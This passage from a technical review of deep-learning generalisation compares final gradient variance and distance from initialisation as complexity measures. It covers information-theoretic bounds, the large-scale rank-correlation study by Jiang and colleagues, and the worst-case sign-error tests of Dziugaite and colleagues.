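Other researchers have found that high learning rates keep gradient variance low by making some regions of the loss unstable. On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the weights overshoot by more each time. In *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020) propose that curvature grows early in training until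 it reaches about this limit, which they call the break-even point. After that, SGD can't stay in regions with higher curvature. A larger learning rate lowers the limit. A smaller batch also lowers it, because the curvature then varies more from one step to the next.

For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the measured curvature was close to the simple prediction of 2/η, and the gradient covariance followed the same pattern. Each figure below is the highest value that the largest eigenvalue of the relevant matrix reached during training.

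| Learning rate | 2/η | Hessian | Gradient covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 26.27 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 211.17 | 3.30 |

Jastrzębski and colleagues found the same effect of the learning rate on the covariance in larger models, including the language model BERT and a DenseNet trained on ImageNet. To derive their prediction, they assumed that the Hessian and the covariance have the same leading direction and grow in proportion, so the prediction relies on a version of the flatness approximation.

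The gradient variance peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a low peak doesn't guarantee a low final value. Jastrzębski and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the lower variance improved generalisation. Large learning rates often improve generalisation, so they could be a common cause, lowering the variance and the generalisation gap through separate mechanisms.

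### Information-theoretic bounds

A network whose weights contained no information about its training set would have no generalisation gap on average. Information-theoretic bounds make this quantitative. If I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training set, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, then

|average gap| ≤ √(2R² I / m)

where R limits how widely the loss varies between examples, and the gap is in loss instead of classification error.

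For SGD, I can be infinite, because exact weights could encode the whole training set in their decimal places. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, get round this by adding imaginary Gaussian noise to every step, in the proof but not in the training. The noise hides small differences between gradients, so a step reveals little about the data if the minibatch gradients vary little. The resulting bound is

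|average gap| ≤ √[(4R²/m) × Σₜ (ηₜ²/σₜ²)(Γₜ + Vₜ)] + flatness term

The sum runs over all training steps. Vₜ is the variance of the minibatch gradient around its mean over the whole data distribution, σₜ is the size of the imaginary noise, and Γₜ is how much the mean gradient changes when the accumulated noise perturbs the weights. The flatness term compares how the total noise affects the training loss with how it affects the loss on new data. More noise shrinks the first term but usually increases the flatness term.

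Neu and colleagues report no experiments and describe their rates as far from tight. For a single pass through the data in small batches, they need a learning rate that shrinks as 1/m to get a bound that falls as m^(−1/3). For convex losses, others had already proved a faster rate of m^(−1/2) with much larger learning rates. Neu and colleagues also write that it is "entirely unclear" whether variance and sensitivity to perturbation are the right quantities to characterise generalisation. When SGD makes several passes through the data, the meaning of Vₜ becomes less clear, because the weights already depend on the examples in the batch.

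Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed Γₜ, which grows during training. After choosing the best noise level, and under some further assumptions, they obtained

average gap ≤ 1.5 × [(R² T/m) × Σₜ ηₜ² Vₜ × tr(H)]^(1/3)

where T is the number of steps and H is the Hessian at the final weights. Halving the gradient variance throughout training lowers this bound by about a fifth.

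The bound is simpler than the one it improves on, but it can still be very loose. With hypothetical values of R = 1, 50,000 examples, 100,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01, a minibatch variance of 1 and a Hessian trace of 100, the bound is about 19, while a ten-class network that guesses uniformly has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. This example illustrates how quickly the bound grows with the length of training.

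In experiments with a one-hidden-layer network on MNIST and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, Wang and Mao found that the estimated bound rose and fell with the actual generalisation gap as they changed the width or the proportion of random labels. They plotted the bound and the gap on a logarithmic scale and gave no figures for how far apart they were. So the bound seems useful for tracking changes in the gap, but its value as a guarantee is doubtful. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) aims to tighten such bounds by making better use of flatness.

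### Low variance after memorisation

Wang and Mao's training curves also provide the most direct argument against using the final value of gradient variance. When some labels were wrong, the variance fell, rose and then fell again. During the first fall, training and test accuracy improved together. While the variance rose, the two accuracies separated as the network began to memorise wrong labels. The variance fell again because the network had finished memorising, so its final value was low even though the network was overfitting badly.

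Gradient variance can be low at the end of training whether a network has memorised its labels or learned from them. Final variance could still help rank networks by generalisation, since a network that has memorised wrong labels might have higher variance than one that has learned true labels and reached the same loss. But this ambiguity makes variance during training more informative than final variance, as the bounds also suggest.

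To test whether the rise in variance matters, Wang and Mao shortened the gradient whenever its norm exceeded the norm from a fixed number of steps earlier. On MNIST with 20% of both training and test labels randomised, test accuracy stayed near 80%, which is close to the best possible score on those test labels. Shortening the gradients also slows training just as memorisation begins, so the benefit may be much the same as that of early stopping.

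### Why noisy training can lead to low variance

The noise in each SGD step depends on tr(Σ), the learning rate and the batch size, whereas the complexity measure is only tr(Σ) at the weights that training reaches. Low gradient variance can therefore be a good sign even though small batches and high learning rates, which make SGD noisier, often improve generalisation.

Jastrzębski and colleagues measured how batch size affects tr(Σ). They trained the same small network with batches of 10 and 100, but always used batches of 128 to estimate the covariance. The trace peaked at 5.56 with batches of 10 and at 10.86 with batches of 100, so at the peaks the gradients varied about half as much between examples in the small-batch run. That run's minibatch gradients still had about five times the variance, because averaging over a tenth as many examples multiplies the variance by ten. Noisy training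 can thus move the weights to regions where gradients differ less between examples.

This distinction also explains why the bound of Neu and colleagues favours large batches, contrary to what usually works in practice. Vₜ is the variance of the minibatch gradient, so a larger batch reduces it directly. In Wang and Mao's experiments, raising the learning rate increased the part of the bound that depends on the training path and decreased the part that depends on flatness. Changing the batch size also moved the two parts in opposite directions. The full bound therefore does not simply favour high or low values of either setting.

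It is less clear that randomness itself helps. Smith and colleagues tested this by taking n smaller steps on each minibatch before moving to the next. To first order in the step size, this has the same random noise as ordinary SGD with one step n times as long, but it weakens the penalty on minibatch gradients by a factor of n. With the learning rate tuned in each case, a Wide-ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.5% with one step per minibatch to 88.8% with 16. This suggests that, at least for this network, the benefit comes less from random movement than from large steps' bias towards weights where minibatch gradients are small and similar.

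## Average rank correlation across thousands of networks

The best-known side-by-side test of the two measures is by Jiang and colleagues. When two of their CIFAR-10 networks differed in only one hyperparameter, the network with the lower final gradient variance had the smaller generalisation gap about 65% of the time. The network that had stayed closer to its initialisation had the smaller gap only about 33% of the time, which is worse than chance.

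### The design

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a convolutional network for every combination, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 networks.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, 0.032, 0.01 for SGD; 0.001, 0.00032, 0.0001 for Adam and RMSProp |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
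| Weight decay | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels per layer |

Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's outputs at each training step. RMSProp, like Adam, adapts the step size for each weight. Each block has three convolutional layers, so the networks had 7, 13 or 25 layers, including the output layer.

Training stopped when the cross-entropy reached about 0.01. Jiang and colleagues excluded the networks that did not reach this value, which were fewer than 5% of the total. The rest classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, so their generalisation gaps were almost the same as their test errors.

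The networks were trained without data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the images, because networks trained with it often couldn't reach the target loss. Augmentation also tends to improve generalisation, so if some networks had used it, a measure could have scored well just by reflecting their higher training loss.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times and also ran it once on SVHN.

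### Scoring a ranking

Kendall's τ compares every pair of networks. A complexity measure orders a pair correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap.

τ = (pairs ordered correctly − pairs ordered wrongly) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a perfectly reversed one, and around 0 for a random one. Here is a made-up example with four networks.

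| Network | Depth | Batch size | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deep | small | 8 | 3 |
| B | deep | large | 10 | 2 |
| C | shallow | small | 12 | 5 |
| D | shallow | large | 14 | 4 |

The measure orders A and B wrongly, and also C and D. It orders the other four pairs correctly, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2, which here is two-thirds. (A tied pair counts as half.)

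This τ doesn't show that the measure ranks networks correctly when they differ in depth and incorrectly when they differ in batch size. The granulated coefficient Ψ separates the two effects by comparing only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. Pairs A–B and C–D differ only in batch size, and τ among them is −1. Pairs A–C and B–D differ only in depth, and τ among them is 1. Ψ is the average of these two values, 0. It excludes pairs A–D and B–C because they differ in both hyperparameters.

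In the real study, each comparison involves three networks that share six hyperparameters and differ in the seventh. There are 729 such groups for each hyperparameter. Averaging τ over the groups gives a coefficient ψ for that hyperparameter, and

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

Of the roughly 2.4 million pairs of networks, Ψ uses only the 15,309 that differ in exactly one hyperparameter.

Jiang and colleagues justify the extra coefficient with a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. In their data, this measure would have a τ of 0.362, higher than that of final gradient variance. Two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, and the deeper network usually generalised better, so depth alone orders many pairs correctly. But depth has only a one-seventh weight in Ψ, so the measure's Ψ would be 0.11.

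When one hyperparameter varies, Ψ removes the influence of the other six, but not of that one. Ψ is also an average, and Dziugaite and colleagues argue that the method can hide both failures and successes of individual measures.

### Why the training loss has to be equal

If the networks don't all stop training at the same loss, low gradient variance can accompany a large generalisation gap because it indicates a closer fit to the training data.

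Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 but trained every network for 100 epochs, regardless of its loss. One of their three architectures was Network-in-Network, which was also the basis for Jiang and colleagues' networks. For these networks, τ with the ordinary generalisation gap was −0.41 for cross-entropy and −0.31 for final gradient variance. Networks that fitted their training data more closely therefore tended to have larger gaps, as did networks with lower final gradient variance.

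Ψ averaged −0.014 for final gradient variance and −0.130 for distance from initialisation across the three architectures. Unequal loss probably explains much of the difference between this gradient result and that of Jiang and colleagues, although the studies also used different hyperparameter values. Distance had a negative Ψ under both stopping rules.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, cross-entropy still had a Ψ of 0.147 because small differences in final loss remained.

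### The main results

The table gives ψ for each hyperparameter, followed by the overall scores. It also includes the parameter norm and the best-performing sharpness measure for comparison. To compute this sharpness measure, Jiang and colleagues searched for the most harmful perturbation that changed each weight by no more than a fraction α′ of its size. They took the largest α′ that kept the training error at or below 10%, and used 1/α′² as the measure.

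| | Final gradient variance | Gradient variance after one epoch | Distance from initialisation | Parameter norm | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.452 | 0.071 | −0.317 | 0.236 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | 0.119 | 0.378 | −0.833 | −0.516 | 0.148 |
| Learning rate | 0.427 | 0.376 | −0.718 | 0.174 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.141 | −0.517 | 0.526 | 0.330 | 0.824 |
| Optimiser | 0.245 | 0.121 | −0.214 | 0.187 | 0.297 |
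| Weight decay | 0.432 | 0.221 | −0.669 | 0.124 | 0.741 |
| Width | 0.230 | 0.037 | −0.166 | −0.170 | 0.269 |
| **Ψ** | 0.292 | 0.098 | −0.341 | 0.052 | 0.516 |
| **τ** | 0.311 | 0.070 | −0.263 | 0.073 | 0.484 |
| Pairs ordered correctly, from Ψ | 65% | 55% | 33% | 53% | 76% |

Final gradient variance has a positive coefficient for all seven hyperparameters, which Jiang and colleagues believed nobody had observed before. It is still only a moderate predictor, ordering about 15 more pairs in every hundred correctly than guessing would, compared with about 26 more for the best sharpness measure.

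Distance from initialisation correlates positively with the generalisation gap only for depth. Its overall correlation is stronger than that of gradient variance, but it is negative, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When two networks are compared, the one that moved further from initialisation has the smaller gap about 67% of the time.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps with random noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a Ψ of 0.256 and a τ of 0.438. Final gradient variance therefore ranked the networks slightly better than the noisy gaps did when one hyperparameter changed, and clearly worse when many changed at once.

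For the noisy copies with 2 points of noise, ψ was 0.717 for depth but only 0.360 for width, because depth changed the gap much more than width did. A coefficient of 0.230 is therefore respectable for width, but final gradient variance's 0.141 for depth is poor, since depth was the hyperparameter for which differences in the gap were easiest to detect.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why final gradient variance predicts generalisation well. The first is its link to flatness. The second is that recent advances such as batch normalisation allow training at higher learning rates, which they argue is stable only if the minibatch gradients have little noise. They did not test either explanation separately.

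### How well the gradient result holds up

The figures in the main results for gradient variance are higher than the average over repeated runs. For distance, the repeats barely change anything.

| | Final gradient variance: τ | Ψ | Distance: τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, main results | 0.311 | 0.292 | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| CIFAR-10, average of five runs | 0.252 | 0.221 | −0.261 | −0.343 |
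| SVHN | 0.059 | 0.131 | 0.177 | −0.220 |

For final gradient variance, the τ in the main results is nearly two standard deviations above the average, and the average is the better estimate. A Ψ of 0.221 means about 61% of pairs are in the right order, not 65%.

The positive coefficient for dropout also disappeared, averaging 0.004 over the five runs with a standard deviation of 0.06. Final gradient variance therefore gave no useful information about the effect of dropout. The coefficient for depth fell to 0.081. Gradient variance after one epoch did no better than chance, with an average τ of −0.025 and Ψ of 0.026.

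On SVHN, final gradient variance orders about 57% of pairs correctly when one hyperparameter changes and 53% overall. Its coefficient is highest for weight decay (0.321) and learning rate (0.246), but only 0.034 for depth and negative for dropout (−0.186). Jiang and colleagues describe the SVHN results as consistent with those on CIFAR-10. That description fits the best sharpness measure, whose Ψ was 0.517, but overstates the consistency of gradient variance.

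Part of the CIFAR-10 result may come from small differences in final loss, since gradients shrink as the loss falls. For batch size, final gradient variance had a coefficient of 0.452 in the main results, hardly more than the 0.440 for cross-entropy. On SVHN, the Ψ of the final loss was about zero (−0.026), and the Ψ of gradient variance was also much lower than on CIFAR-10. These results fit the explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because for dropout on CIFAR-10 the coefficient was −0.402 for cross-entropy and slightly positive for gradient variance. A direct test would compare networks at exactly the same loss or adjust the variance for the remaining loss.

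As in the thought experiment, distance has a positive τ on SVHN because it tracks the effect of depth. Deeper networks trained on SVHN always had a smaller gap when nothing else changed, and a measure reflecting only depth would have a τ of about 0.62. Distance had a coefficient of 0.887 for depth and negative coefficients for the other six hyperparameters, including −0.860 for dropout. τ alone would suggest that distance predicts generalisation on SVHN and does so better than gradient variance, but Ψ leads to the opposite conclusion on both points.

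### Why distance points the wrong way

Distance fails as a predictor because several changes that improve generalisation also move the weights further from their initial values. The paper doesn't report how distance changed with each setting, but the published coefficients establish this for dropout, learning rate and weight decay.

For dropout, the network with the higher rate had the smaller gap in about 98% of comparisons, and the network that moved further had the smaller gap in about 92%. Both must be true in at least 90% of comparisons, so the network with more dropout also moved further in those comparisons. The same calculation gives the other minimum figures in the table, apart from the effect of ties.

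| Change | Comparisons in which it shrank the gap | Comparisons in which the network that moved further had the smaller gap | Comparisons in which the change moved the weights further |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dropout | 98% | 92% | at least 90% |
| Higher learning rate | 87% | 86% | at least 73% |
| More weight decay | 87% | 83% | at least 70% |

Distance from initialisation had negative coefficients for both dropout and batch size. Jiang and colleagues draw attention to randomness in training, since dropout and small batches both make each step noisier. They suggest that raising the dropout rate at least partly causes the norms to grow, which they call unexpected because larger norms should in principle mean more capacity and more overfitting.

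*Weight Expansion* (2022) gives some indirect support. It reports experiments on VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with dropout rates of 0, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45. Weight volume, which describes how widely the weights spread out, increased with the dropout rate, and larger weight volumes went with smaller generalisation gaps. Weight volume isn't a distance from initialisation, but here too dropout made the weights more spread out while improving generalisation.

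For learning rate and weight decay, the paper gives no separate explanation, but longer steps and the pull towards zero are plausible ones.

Training length may also matter. Jiang and colleagues counted the steps each network took to reach a cross-entropy of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the coefficients for the number of steps were −0.861 for dropout, −0.628 for weight decay and +0.440 for depth. The coefficients for distance were similar, at −0.833, −0.669 and +0.526. The coefficients for steps and distance had the same sign for six of the seven hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 and for all seven on SVHN.

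This suggests that distance partly reflects how long a network took to train, as the random-walk account would predict. It would also explain why depth is the exception. In most comparisons, the deeper network reached the target loss in fewer steps, moved less in total despite having more layers, and had the smaller gap. But this is an inference from matching correlations, and a third factor could affect both the number of steps and the distance.

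Weight decay could have explained the whole negative correlation between distance from initialisation and the generalisation gap, if distance mainly measured the strength of weight decay. Jiang and colleagues tested this by looking only at networks trained without weight decay. The correlation was still negative, so weight decay is not the sole cause.

The result also holds in other versions of the experiment. When distance was measured with spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms, Ψ was −0.257. When Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the Frobenius distance had a Ψ of −0.269.

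Over the five CIFAR-10 runs, distance had an average coefficient of −0.150 for width, almost the same as the number of parameters, which had −0.149. The number of parameters always rises with width, so distance probably also rose with width in nearly every comparison. In the fully connected networks that Nagarajan and Kolter trained, however, distance mostly stayed flat or fell as width increased.

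Batch normalisation may be one reason for the difference, because merging it into the convolutional weights rescales the final weights. The paper doesn't say whether Jiang and colleagues rescaled the initial weights in the same way. If they didn't, some of the measured distance would come from the rescaling rather than from training.

In this study, distance from initialisation clearly fails to rank networks correctly when they are trained with different amounts of dropout, learning rates or weight decay. The results are still consistent with the theorems about distance, which don't guarantee a correct ranking.

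### Replacing the initialisation with the origin

The PAC-Bayes measures allow a more direct test of whether the initialisation is a useful reference point. In the form that Jiang and colleagues used, the measure is

D² / (4σ²) + constants

where D is the distance from initialisation and σ is the noise level that the network tolerates. They also computed a version with the parameter norm in place of D, and one with 1/σ² alone. All three use the same σ, so any difference in their rankings comes from the numerator.

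| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from initialisation, divided by 4σ² | 0.064 | 0.066 |
| Squared distance from the origin, divided by 4σ² | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| 1/σ² alone | 0.303 | 0.346 |

Switching the reference point from the initialisation to the origin increases the share of pairs in the right order from 53% to 68%. The coefficient rises from 0.042 to 0.705 for learning rate, from −0.179 to 0.564 for weight decay, and from −0.457 to −0.076 for dropout. A measure that uses the worst perturbation instead of random noise also improves, with Ψ rising from 0.248 to 0.398.

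Distance from the origin adds very little, because 1/σ² alone does about as well. Jiang and colleagues observed the same thing when they removed the norm from these measures. More likely, tolerance to noise predicts the gap, and multiplying by the distance from initialisation cancels most of this information. For instance, a network trained with a high learning rate may tolerate more noise, which lowers the measure, but it has also moved further from initialisation, which raises it.

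Centring the bound on the initialisation can therefore make it tighter and still make it worse at ranking networks.

Zhang and Louis computed the version centred on the origin for a ResNet-50 trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The values were nearly the same for all three datasets, although the test errors were very different. Jiang and colleagues couldn't have found this weakness in their experiments, because they never ranked networks trained on different datasets against each other.

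### Mutual information and the missing sign

Ψ can't distinguish a measure that affects generalisation from one that only changes alongside it when a hyperparameter changes. Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to a causal test with a third score, conditional mutual information. For a random pair of networks, the score is the fraction by which knowing which one has the higher value of the measure reduces the uncertainty about which one has the larger gap. A score of 0 means the measure gives no information about this, and 1 means it gives complete information.

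Before any hyperparameters are taken into account, the score depends only on the share q of pairs that the measure orders correctly:

score = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

In the example with four networks, q is two-thirds and the score is 0.082. Reversing the measure would change q to one-third but leave the score the same. A measure that orders every pair wrongly gets a perfect score of 1, because reversing its predictions makes them all correct.

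With the τ values from the main results, this formula gives 0.071 for final gradient variance and 0.050 for distance, which match the published scores. At this stage, the score therefore depends only on the size of τ, not its sign.

The conditional version repeats the calculation with the values of one or two hyperparameters known for both networks, and takes the lowest result over all such choices as the final score. The idea comes from an algorithm for discovering causes, which drops the link between two quantities if they become independent once some other set of variables is known. For example, a measure that correlates with the gap only because of depth should score zero once depth is known.

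| Measure | Ψ | Final mutual information score |
|---|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Spectral bound, origin as reference | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| Final gradient variance | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Parameter norm | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Gradient variance after one epoch | 0.098 | 0.001 |

The spectral bound is a convolutional relative of the margin bound by Bartlett and colleagues. It scores slightly higher than final gradient variance, although it is one of the worst measures in the study at ranking networks in the direction that theory predicts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores direction but still regard the spectral bound as informative. One could reverse its ranking to predict generalisation, but that would not support the theory behind it. The same is true of distance from initialisation, which scores about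 three times as high as the parameter norm but also ranks networks in the wrong direction.

Conditioning can also raise the score of a measure that works in opposite directions for different hyperparameters. In the example with four networks, the measure orders both pairs of equal depth wrongly. Once depth is known, only those pairs have an uncertain order, so the score rises from 0.082 to 1. Similarly, in the real data, the score for distance rose from 0.050 with no hyperparameters known to 0.156 with depth known, probably because distance had a positive coefficient only for depth.

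A score above zero is weak evidence of a causal link. Jiang and colleagues conditioned on at most two hyperparameters because larger sets took too much computation, so a correlation produced jointly by three or more hyperparameters could remain. Conditioning on all seven is impossible in principle, since nothing would be left to vary. The method also assumes that hyperparameters affect generalisation only by changing some complexity measure. If dropout improves generalisation in a way that no measure in the study captures, a measure that dropout also changes can appear to explain the improvement.

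## Worst-case tests and the criticism of averages

A complexity measure can do well on average and still be wrong every time about one particular change to a network. Dziugaite and colleagues argue that averages hide such failures, and that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst performance. They tested 24 measures this way, including two versions of the distance from initialisation, and each failed completely under at least one change. Gradient variance was not among the 24 measures.

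### A valid bound that doesn't explain the error

The argument starts from the support vector machine, a linear classifier whose error bound grows with the length of its weight vector, even though lengthening the vector doesn't change its predictions. Why it generalises depends on how the number of input dimensions, p, compares with the number of examples, n. Any linear classifier that fits all the examples has an error of at most about p/n, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples this is 0.001, so it hardly matters which of these classifiers the algorithm picks. With a million dimensions the bound is 100, so something else must explain why the classifier generalises, if it still does.

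The other explanation is that the two classes lie far apart. Suppose some weight vector w* classifies every possible input correctly with the required margin. The error is then at most about ρ‖w*‖/n for any number of dimensions, where ρ is the radius of the data and n is the number of training examples. With ρ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 50 and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.005.

In practice w* is usually unknown, so researchers might instead use the trained vector w, which is never longer than w*. The length of w is informative only because the algorithm makes it reflect the separation between the classes. A study that trained support vector machines on many datasets might find an excellent rank correlation between norm and error, but readers couldn't tell from that correlation that the norm doesn't determine the error.

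Dziugaite and colleagues don't conclude that such bounds are useless. They think every useful theory has a limited scope and should be judged by whether it predicts correctly over a carefully chosen family of changes.

This standard is loosely connected to causation. A formula that captured the true causes of generalisation would predict correctly after every possible change to the quantities that affect it, so a complete causal explanation has to pass the worst-case test. Passing doesn't prove causation when the experiment covers only some changes, and Dziugaite and colleagues don't claim to identify causes. A measure can also fail the test while tracking a real cause. Suppose the generalisation gap is the sum of two effects, and making a network deeper lowers the first by 1 point and raises the second by 3. A measure that perfectly tracks the first effect will predict a smaller gap, but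 the gap will grow by 2 points.

### Sign-error and robust sign-error

An **environment** is a pair of hyperparameter settings that differ in only one hyperparameter, such as two otherwise identical networks with 2 and 3 blocks of layers. The experimenter trains several networks with each setting, using different random seeds, and compares every network from one setting with every network from the other. The **sign-error** of a measure in that environment is

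average over pairs of ½ [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

where G and C are the generalisation gap and the measure for the first network, and G′ and C′ are the same quantities for the second. Each pair contributes 0 if the measure and the gap change in the same direction, 1 if they change in opposite directions, and ½ for a tie. Here is a made-up environment with two seeds per setting.

| Network | Blocks | Gap (points) | Measure |
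|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| D | 3 | 11 | 7 |

The deeper network has the smaller gap in all four comparisons. The measure is also lower for the deeper network in three of them, but in the fourth, between A and D, it rises from 6 to 7, so the sign-error is ¼.

The **robust sign-error** is the largest sign-error in any environment. If a measure has a sign-error of 0 in nine environments and 1 in the tenth, its average is 0.1 and its robust sign-error is 1. The average corresponds to a rank correlation Ψ of about 0.8, because Ψ is roughly one minus twice the average sign-error. A coin flip has an expected sign-error of 0.5 in every environment, so it does better than this measure by the worst-case standard.

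### The experiment and the noise filter

Dziugaite and colleagues used convolutional networks similar to those of Jiang and colleagues. They combined five learning rates from 0.001 to 0.01, five depths from 2 to 6 blocks, five widths from 200 to 400 channels, two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN) and four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000. This gave 1,000 settings, and they trained ten networks with each. They dropped 300 of the 10,000 runs for failing to reach a cross-entropy of 0.01 and a training accuracy above 99%.

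They divided every measure by the number of training examples, m, before taking the square root. The Frobenius distance D therefore became D/√m, and the spectral version changed in the same way.

Each environment contains up to 100 pairs of networks, and the study made 1.6 million comparisons in total. (The total matches the design only if it counts each pair of settings twice, once in each direction.)

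Test error is only an estimate, so when two networks generalise almost equally well, chance can decide which one appears better. To deal with this, Dziugaite and colleagues gave each pair a weight proportional to

max(0, (1 − 2e^(−NΔ²/2))² − ½)

where N is the number of test images and Δ the difference between the two measured gaps. The squared term is a lower limit on the probability that the networks' true gaps are in the same order as the measured ones. With 10,000 test images, the weight is zero for any difference below about 2 percentage points.

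For two networks with 10% error, the typical sampling error in the difference is at most about 0.4 points, so the filter also removes many differences that are probably real. The conclusions therefore apply only to fairly large changes in generalisation.

They then discarded environments with too few useful pairs, keeping only those with an effective sample size (the squared sum of the pairs' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights) of at least 12. Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments remained, because all the networks had far more parameters than they needed and so changing the width hardly affected the gap.

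The filter lowered the average sign-error of many measures, as expected if noise had made some comparisons unpredictable, but it did not seem to affect the worst cases.

### No measure passed

Dziugaite and colleagues found that all 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, including the Frobenius and spectral distances from initialisation. Each measure predicted the wrong direction for all random seeds in at least one environment.

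The paper shows the results for individual measures as shaded bars without numbers, and its text doesn't discuss the two distances separately. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues released the measures and gaps for all the networks in the study's public code repository, *robust generalization measures*, so others can recompute the scores.

Most measures reliably predicted the effect of changing the training-set size. The exceptions included measures based on products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with the training set, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Their average sign-errors were usually low, so an average could easily have hidden these failures.

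The two distances probably did well here, but largely because they were divided by √m. When the training set doubles, D/√m falls unless the distance grows by more than 41%. At the rates that Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, the distance would typically grow by 19% to 32%. The number of parameters divided by m always falls when the training set grows, although it contains no information about the trained weights.

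Many measures were wrong in most of the environments that varied depth. Some PAC-Bayes measures did better, including one based on how much noise a network tolerates when the noise is scaled to the size of each weight. This measure worked well when depth went from 3 to 4 blocks but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

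**Width.** Every measure had a robust sign-error close to 1, but few environments were left to test.

No measure was robust to switching the dataset between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On SVHN alone, every measure had a robust sign-error of 1 overall, but many were correct in most environments. The path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along every path through the network, correctly predicted the effect of depth in every SVHN environment.

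*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) later reached similar conclusions. It found that measures based on flatness and paths were the most robust and those based on Frobenius norms the least. Many measures again had a sign-error of 1 for at least one change.

### Is the worst case too strict?

A measure that is right about almost every change is useful even if it fails in one part of the experiment, but a robust sign-error of 1 gives it the same score as a measure that is always wrong. All 24 measures got this score, so the maximum alone doesn't help to choose between them.

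Dziugaite and colleagues answer this by also reporting the 90th percentile of the sign-errors and by examining each type of change separately. If the 90th percentile is low, the measure is reliable in nine-tenths of the environments, and the next step is to find out what the others have in common. For example, the PAC-Bayes measure that divides the distance from the origin by the tolerated noise failed on SVHN in ten environments where depth changed, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training examples. It also failed in 16 environments where width changed, all with 2-block networks, higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 examples.

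This reply is good and much more informative than the headline result. But a scope chosen after seeing the failures is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new networks. The 90th percentile can also miss a systematic failure. If width environments make up less than a tenth of the total, a measure can be wrong about all of them and still have a 90th-percentile error of zero.

One reviewer of the paper by Dziugaite and colleagues saw no formal reason to prefer the worst case to the average, and called the appeal to a theory's weakest link merely poetic. The choice seems to depend on the purpose. An average is reasonable for choosing between networks similar to those in the study, but a claim to explain generalisation should hold under each change it covers.

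Another reviewer pointed out that the maximum depends on the set of environments, and suspected that the results would be quite different with only two widths. Adding environments can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all environments with the same change, such as 2 to 3 blocks, regardless of the other hyperparameters, some measures had a robust sign-error well below 1. They see this as a sign that pooling hides failures, but it also means the main result depends on how finely one divides the comparisons.

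Chance may also account for some of the worst cases. An environment with 12 equally weighted pairs could contain as few as three networks with one setting and four with the other. If the gap changes in the same direction for all 12 pairs, a measure unrelated to the gap has a 1 in 35 chance of getting every pair wrong. A few such failures are likely among thousands of environments. But chance can't explain the results for depth, where many measures failed in most environments.

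A third reviewer thought the method was very close to the conditional mutual information test that Jiang and colleagues had already used, since that test also takes a minimum. Dziugaite and colleagues replied that the earlier test takes its minimum over *which* hyperparameters are known, but still averages over their values. If a measure fails only in 2-block networks, its score with depth known still averages in the deeper networks, where it works. The reviewer was unconvinced, but the two tests can disagree.

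During review, the area chair noticed that the code for the spectral distance took the spectral norm of a convolutional layer's filter weights, which is not the spectral norm of the operation the layer performs on an image. Dziugaite and colleagues corrected this with an exact calculation and saw no noticeable change in their findings. In the final assessment of their paper, the area chair called the results valuable and said a fuller comparison with the earlier study was essential.

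A measure can also be informative despite a robust sign-error of 1. In a separate experiment, Dziugaite and colleagues predicted the size of the gap with a linear function of each measure, chosen to minimise the largest average squared error in any of the 1,000 settings. Many measures did better than predicting the same gap for every network, and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures and the path norm were among the best.

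### The conflict over learning rates

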